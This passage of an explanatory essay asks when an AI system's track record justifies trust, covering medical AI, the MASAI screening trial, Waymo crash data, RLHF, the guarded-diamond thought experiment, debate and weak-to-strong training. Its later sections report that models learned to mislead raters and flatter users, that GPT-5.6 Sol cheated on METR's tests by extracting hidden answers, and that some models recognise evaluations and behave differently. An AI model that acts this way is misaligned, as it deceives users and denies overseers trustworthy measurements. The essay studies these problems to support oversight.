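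Further testing on the records would not have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, while 5% of those with asthma die if they go to intensive care and 20% if they go home. The hospital sends all asthmatics to intensive care, so its records show a death rate of 5% for them and 10% for other patients. A model that rates asthmatics as safer will be right about every new batch of records as long as the hospital keeps that policy. But if doctors act on the model and send asthmatics home, 20% of them will die.

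In this case somebody noticed the fault by reading a rule. A trial that sent patients home at random would also have revealed it, but some of the asthmatics might have died.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that these networks could score almost perfectly on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks had learned shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the test data but not in use. These included lettering on the X-rays and the position of the patients, which both differed between the collections. The same year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on detecting COVID-19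 from scans and X-rays and judged none of the models fit for use in hospitals.

Commercial products can have the same weakness. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model by the software company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area of 0.63, while guessing would give 0.5. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Just 12% of its alerts were right, partly because only about 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

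A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggests that even 0.63 may overstate the model's accuracy. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood test, the model did about as well as guessing. Its predictions may have depended on orders that reflected the doctors' suspicions, much as Clever Hans's answers depended on cues from his audience. Epic has since revised the model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures describe an older version. They still show why a hospital should want results from a source other than the developer.

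### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The mammography study of 2019 compared two methods of prediction on past data. The Swedish MASAI trial has since tested the use of AI in a working screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

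The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
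| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to show that screening with AI was not much worse, which they defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore only narrowly met the limit, and the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers, despite the headline in AusDoc.

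The other results were better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient, yet finding them still raises the measured sensitivity. But sensitivity for invasive cancers, which are more likely to matter, also rose. Specificity didn't fall, so the extra detections didn't bring more false alarms.

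This is very good evidence for premise 3, since the groups of women differed only by chance and the researchers waited to find out whose cancers the screening had missed. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the record is of radiologists working with one AI system in Sweden, and it would not justify letting the system read mammograms alone. The trial also counted cancers rather than deaths, which would take many more years to count.

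### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The law requires companies like Waymo to report crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its cars have driven, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

Deciding whom to compare the cars with is harder. Human drivers crash much more often late at night, when taxis are busy. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, therefore compared 127 million miles of Waymo driving, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places and at the same times. The Waymo cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 90% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury (uncertainty range 78% to 100%). The researchers work for Waymo, but Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that the company's new studies of time and location have passed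 peer review at Traffic Injury Prevention. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted crashes into eleven types and found none that was significantly more common with Waymo. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It tries to correct for the fact that Waymo has to report scrapes a human driver would never mention. The three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three had to agree. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test, 68% fewer than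 the about 200 expected at the human rate.

The analysis has not yet passed peer review, and Teoh and colleagues admit that the judgments are subjective. They also could not match the areas exactly. For San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was only 35% lower, the human figures include Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. Since crashes are more common in dense areas, the mismatch probably made Waymo look worse than it was.

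About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is fairly convincing, because empty cars can't explain why there were fewer violent crashes, though they may account for some of the reduction in injuries.

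Waymo's data up to June 2026 also show what the rule of three means in practice. In three cities its cars had driven without a single crash that seriously injured or killed anyone:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo's rate could be as high as (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

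All three records are perfect, but only the first two are long enough to show that Waymo does better than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would have about a 15% chance of having none.

The record is still too short to support a conclusion about deaths alone. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, and the company says it cannot yet draw a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes. Any death would increase the distance required.

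The record also doesn't cover everything that could go wrong. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its software in December to correct this. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash figures, so even an excellent crash record could not have revealed the fault, and people had to watch for that particular mistake.

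Waymo's record is also weak evidence about driverless cars in general. In simulation and track tests reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver. The comparison with ordinary roads is rough, but the difference is enormous. Another study, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that accidents with automated vehicles were less likely than accidents with human drivers in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Other companies could have a record as good as Waymo's without anyone knowing, because they don't have to publish their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out.

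Even for Waymo, the published comparisons leave out motorways. They also leave out winter driving, since Waymo's main cities get little snow, and they combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that it tests each new version separately before release. That policy is reasonable, but it means that passengers today rely partly on the company's internal tests and partly on the public record of its older software.

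Whether the cars are safer than humans also depends on which humans we compare them with. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, since those drivers are on its roads too. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a ride with a sober, careful friend would need to compare the taxi with drivers like that friend, for the same reason that Hinton's patients needed to know more than the two surgeons' average cure rates. Still, premise 3 is true of Waymo's cars on the city streets where they have driven most, at least for crashes that cause injuries.

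### Where people can build a record at all

Psychologists have studied a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. In a joint 2009 paper on when to trust intuition, they largely agreed. To develop reliable intuition, experts need an environment in which the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders have both, but people who pick stocks or predict politics years ahead do not, and Kahneman and Klein warned that such people can feel just as confident.

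These conditions also suggest where an AI system can build a record worth relying on. Past success is weak evidence about the next case if the task lacks regularity, and nobody can count the failures without feedback. City driving meets both conditions fairly well, because traffic patterns change little from week to week and a crash is obvious at once.

Feedback can also be missing for only some cases, such as the cars that police never search. A court that uses a program to predict who will commit a crime while on bail never learns whether the defendants it kept in jail would have committed one.

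AI systems need prompt feedback for a somewhat different reason than the one Kahneman and Klein had in mind. A fire commander who heard the outcome of each decision two years later would learn very little, but a network can learn from records of any age. With slow feedback, though, the system or its surroundings may change before the record is complete. The first women joined the MASAI trial in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, so a hospital that buys an AI system because of the trial may well get newer software than the trial tested.

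*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that explanations of opaque systems are often unreliable or misleading, and that regulators should focus on validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable and consistent. It calls for independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after deployment. Testing after deployment would help with the Swedish hospital's problem, because testers could compare the new software's results with those of the trial. But the paper leaves open how far anybody can assess the validity of a system that keeps changing. If a developer replaces its system every month and it takes two years to learn the right answers, no version will have a complete record while people are still using it.

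## Systems that learn what their judges approve

A dog's trainer knows where she hid the drugs, so she can reward the dog for finding them. Chatbot developers often don't know the right answer. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell which answers are right, training rewards answers that seem right. This is probably the strongest objection to the dog argument, because a good record with such judges may show only that the system is good at satisfying them.

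### How approval comes apart from truth

In the usual version of RLHF, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer in training. The developers then adjust the main model's weights to raise its scores from the reward model. The correct answer affects this process only if the raters know it or can work it out.

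Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A rater approves all the right answers but misses 30% of the errors, so she approves 12 of the 40 wrong answers and 72 answers in all. If the model improves to 70 right answers, she approves those 70 and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, or 79 in all. A rater who always misses 30% of errors therefore still rewards accuracy, though less strongly than a perfect rater would.

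But how many errors she misses depends on what they look like. Suppose the model still gets only 60 answers right, but now writes the wrong ones more fluently and adds invented references, so that she misses 60% of them. She approves 60 + 24 = 84. The model has gained more approval than it did by improving, and it is no more accurate than before. In general,

approval = a + m(1 − a)

where a is the share of answers that are right and m the share of errors the rater misses. One more percentage point of accuracy adds (1 − m) points of approval, so if she misses nearly every error, accuracy earns almost nothing. Which change training produces also depends on which is easier to make, and on hard questions it may be easier to sound right than to be right.

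The problem is worse if raters reject true answers that conflict with their beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed ratings Anthropic had collected and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Training that rewards agreement can cause this behavior even in a model with no intent to deceive.

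### A disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two models that were small by the standards of the time. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

For the questions, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

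The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not tell the judges which answers came from the model after RLHF.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
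| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the models' accuracy. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The first model's invented quotations and statistics became more persuasive, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program the model wrote before RLHF had passed 58.3%.

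Many people cited these results as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious problems in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after 482. The paper estimates that the model therefore lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

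The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The code had also often cut short the problem descriptions given to the programming model, but the critics did not retrain that model or repeat the study with human evaluators. In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect on programs. Wen and colleagues reply there that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

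The critics are right that the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But their correction worked partly by giving the reward model the passage, which nobody can do for a task that no judge can check. Neither version of the experiment tested the case that matters most for the dog argument, in which the model has the relevant information and the judge doesn't.

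*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant trained on customer ratings in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the conversation. As training went on, the ratings rose while the customer's benefit fell, until the customer would have been better off buying nothing. When the customer rated the assistant after learning how the purchase had turned out, ratings and benefit rose together.

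Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then counted the assistant's false claims. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't specify the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features. They concluded that its claims to customers had come to depend less on the facts, though it had not become much more confused about them.

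The percentages don't carry over to commercial chatbots, because the models were small, the raters in training were simulated, and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction. The direction of the effect is still what we would expect from the formula. Related evidence comes from politics, where *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

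All these researchers could detect the problem because they had the right answers. If testers also have them, they can count the errors of a system trained by RLHF as easily as those of any other, and the objection does not affect premise 2. But the objection does undermine a record of high ratings and satisfied users, which may be the only record available when nobody can check the answers.

### The guarded diamond

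*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to train a system to share information that its judges lack. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano founded.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. People can follow some of the sequences, such as closing a door when a robber approaches, but most are far too complicated. The video would look perfect even if one of these let the robber swap the diamond for a fake, or tampered with the camera so that it kept showing a diamond.

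To predict that video correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond has gone, although nothing in the video shows it. The researchers therefore want to train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the correct answers only for simple scenes, where they are sure what happened. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly about the complicated ones.

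Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the system has computed about the diamond's location into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In simple scenes the person is right, so the two reporters agree. When the robber has left a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

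Suppose people label 1,000 simple scenes. If every label is right, both reporters match all 1,000, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. If people get ten scenes wrong, the translator matches 990 labels and the simulator still matches 1,000, because it also predicts the mistakes. Training would then favour the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical case of where this could lead, in which someone asks such a system for an important superintelligent insight and it tells him that his outgroup causes all problems.

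The example is a thought experiment and doesn't show that real training tends to produce human simulators. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the system has already worked out what is happening. But they wanted a method that would succeed even in the worst case, a stricter standard than engineers usually apply. They also think installing more independent sensors is sensible, but don't want safety to depend on the system never finding a way to fool them all. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. A later account of their approach, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still sets out to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

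The thought experiment answers the argument that a good record on checkable tasks is evidence about uncheckable ones. The translator and the simulator have the same perfect record wherever people can check and differ only where people can't, so a longer record of the same kind would not tell them apart. We would need some reason other than the record to think that the system is translating rather than simulating before we could expect its skill to carry over, as we do with a dog's nose.

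### Three measurements of one model

A system can learn to satisfy judges that aren't human. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

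METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how one scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
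|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

Suppose a dog finds a hidden sample by following the examiner's footprints. If we count the trial as a success, we overestimate the dog's sense of smell. If we count it as a failure, we may underestimate the dog, because it might have smelled the sample without the footprints. If we leave the trial out, we have less evidence. In METR's case, this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

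METR's usual method seems the most sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since a customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that only passes the test. But METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, even though a computer scored every attempt. It had to use other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

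The lowest figure also depends on METR having noticed the cheating. Any cheating it missed would have counted as success, just as the rater in the earlier example approves the errors she misses.

### When a model can recognise a test

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and can change their behaviour accordingly (summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment in which it was being evaluated.

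A system that behaves differently during tests can build up a misleading record. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected when they were being tested for emissions and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

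Suppose that a system passed 300 independent tests but recognised 240 of them as tests, and that its behaviour in those tells us nothing about its behaviour in use. Only the other 60 tests then count, so by the rule of three the failure rate in use could be as high as 5% instead of 1%. If the system recognised all 300, the tests put no upper limit on that rate. Testers usually won't know how many tests the system recognised.

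A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it. People recognise driving tests too, and most still stop at red lights afterwards. But we know roughly how people's behaviour in a driving test relates to their later driving, and we have much less evidence of this for a new model. Where someone can check results from actual use, as with Waymo's crashes, they are more informative because we don't have to infer behaviour in use from behaviour in a test.

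Recognition also makes an improving record harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Fewer false alerts from a dog in a well-run test would not raise this concern.

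### Cues, dogs and independent labels

Defenders of the analogy can reply that dogs try to please people too. Handlers may cue them, as the experiment in the church suggested, and a dog may alert just to get a treat. If a trainer rewarded a dog whenever she believed a bag contained drugs, without ever opening one, the dog might well learn to respond to her beliefs. So the source of the reward matters, not whether the learner is an animal or a machine.

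This reply narrows the objection considerably. But a double-blind test can deal with a cued dog because somebody outside the room knows where the sample is. Removing the questioner would not help with a model that has learned during training what people generally find convincing. And where nobody knows the answer, testers have nothing to compare the model's answers with.

The objection largely doesn't apply to many AI systems, because their developers never trained them on approval. The network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms learned from records of which women later developed it. Those records didn't depend on whether radiologists found the network's predictions persuasive, so the network had no opportunity to learn to persuade them. Such a network can still learn shortcuts, but testers can look for those by trying it on images from other hospitals.

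An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some support to the idea that rewarding approval caused the problem, though it used the same disputed set-up. When they rewarded their models for correct answers instead of predicted approval, accuracy rose, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers increased much less. On the reading questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

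Labels aren't always as independent as they look. If developers train a network on radiologists' opinions of X-rays, rather than on biopsies or later diagnoses, they reward it for predicting what a radiologist would conclude, which makes it a human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' sense. If the radiologists overlook a certain kind of tumour, a network that also overlooks it can still get a perfect score when tested against the same radiologists, while one that finds the tumours will seem to be giving false alarms.

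Developers may also train a single general-purpose model by rewarding it both for proofs that a computer accepts and for advice that people like. An excellent record on proofs would be a good reason to rely on its next proof, but a much weaker reason to rely on its advice.

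## Checking work that no human can judge directly

When nobody can tell whether an answer is right, people can still look for evidence about whoever gave it. Most of us choose doctors and mechanics this way. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably decide between two experts who disagree, and described five kinds of evidence the layperson could use. Several of these are weaker when the expert is an AI model. Researchers have therefore developed methods, called scalable oversight, that help less capable judges supervise work they could not assess unaided.

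### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Suppose two surgeons disagree about whether a woman should have an operation on her back. On Goldman's account, she can consider:

- the arguments each surgeon offers, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other surgeons agree with each of them
- what people qualified to judge surgeons think of the two, including the qualifications they have awarded them
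- whether either surgeon has interests or biases that might affect the advice, such as a fee for operating
- how their earlier patients have done

Goldman thought the last of these, the track record, might be the best evidence a layperson can get. She can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the date of an eclipse, but she can look at the sky when the day comes. She can check a model's predictions just as well, and the Waymo and breast-screening results support premise 3 in the same way. But she has no track record to go on for a question that nothing will settle in time.

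A layperson who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman considered this a fallible sign of expertise, and it is even less reliable in a chatbot trained on people's approval.

A model doesn't earn a fee, but the company that sells it does, and training may have made the model inclined to agree with its users. The patient could test for this inclination by asking a chatbot about the operation in two separate conversations, saying in one that she hopes to have it and in the other that she dreads it. If the advice changes with her stated wishes, she has a reason to discount it. If it doesn't, she has ruled out one bias, but there may be others she hasn't thought of.

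The other two kinds of evidence, agreement and appraisal, come from other experts. If no human can judge the work, those experts have to be models too. Goldman pointed out that agreement means little unless the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement gives us no further reason to believe him.

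### Second opinions from other models

If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority will be correct about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be correct only 80% of the time, so the second and third models add nothing.

Real models fall between these two cases, often closer to the second. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have picked it out without already knowing it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 forecasting questions and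 found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much of this agreement goes beyond chance. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. An older measure, on which Goel and colleagues built theirs, is

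k = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

They applied the refined measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Both findings come largely from tests with fixed answers, and nobody has fully explained them, but they weaken the hope that better models will provide better second opinions.

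AI judges have a similar problem, because they tend to accept mistakes that they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues asked models to grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a model from the rival Llama family right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

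A second model's opinion is still useful when it differs from the first. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so the user has a reason to stop and look further. Agreement between them is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

### Debate

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* discusses an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help and others want to rob the child. One hope is that the candidates could criticise one another, so the child would only have to check simple facts to find the best one.

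Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which made the better case. Developers can then train the models to win. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page lease lets the tenant sublet. One model quotes a clause on page 40 that permits it, and the other quotes a clause on page 212 that cancels the first for this building. The judge now has to read two clauses instead of 300 pages.

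The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which may be false for some questions. A dishonest debater could hide a mistake in one step of a hundred-step argument, and an opponent who was sure the conclusion was false might still be unable to find it. Theorists have proposed more complicated rules to deal with this.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, though a program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but any of the judges could have answered the questions by reading the story. When no human can judge the work, access to the source material isn't enough.

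Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no special access to the answers and argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic.

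Among people who read a debate, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final figure appears to be 53 people out of 92, which could plausibly be above 50% by chance alone. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. The result suggests that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but it does not show that they become reliable enough to decide anything important.

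Judges who felt sure were more often right. People who rated their confidence after a debate at 85 or more out of 100 chose the right answer 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference, perhaps because the judges made too many of the same errors.

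Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether it was right, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

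Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training. In the ordinary version, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as we would expect from the formula for approval in the last section. With debate, accuracy stayed high for much longer. It also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

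But Kenton and colleagues first had to limit the length of the critic's answers. When the critic could write as much as it liked, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtler points. Even on a task they couldn't check, developers would probably notice a critic that always won, but they would find it much harder to notice one that won slightly too often.

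### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, researchers leave the weak judge as it is. They train a strong model on the judge's labels, mistakes included, and hope that the model will do better than the judge.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, with a small model standing in for people and a large one for a future system beyond human ability. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers, and calculated

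share of the gap recovered = (trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the student would have scored 90% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered more when the training encouraged it to stay confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's labels. But strong models usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because reward models do this task in RLHF.

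A student can beat its teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The student can easily learn the teacher's mistakes if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and always takes sarcasm for praise. A strong model trained on those labels could learn to label sarcasm as positive, even if it recognises the sarcasm. It would then be acting like the human simulator in the story of the guarded diamond. Burns and colleagues warned that future systems may imitate human errors more easily than present models imitate the errors of small ones.

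Goel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, students trained on the teachers' labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers 86.3%. Training on the teachers' labels therefore closed a little under half the gap, which fits the earlier result. On questions that the teacher got wrong and a student trained on correct answers got right, students trained on the teacher's labels were right 72% of the time, so they often overcame their teachers' mistakes. Students gained more when they and their teachers had made different mistakes before training. If models' errors continue to converge, using one model to teach another may therefore help less.

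### Splitting the work into parts

People can sometimes check a large piece of work by checking its parts. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge each summary by reading only the text it was based on, so nobody had to read the whole book to give feedback. A few of the book summaries were as good as those written by people who had read the book, but most were clearly worse.

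This method assumes that if every part is right, the whole is too. That holds for a formal proof, but it may not hold for a summary of a novel built from chapter summaries. If a character hides a letter in chapter 2 and it matters only in chapter 20, a good summary of chapter 2 might leave it out, and no one judging only that chapter's summary would see a mistake.

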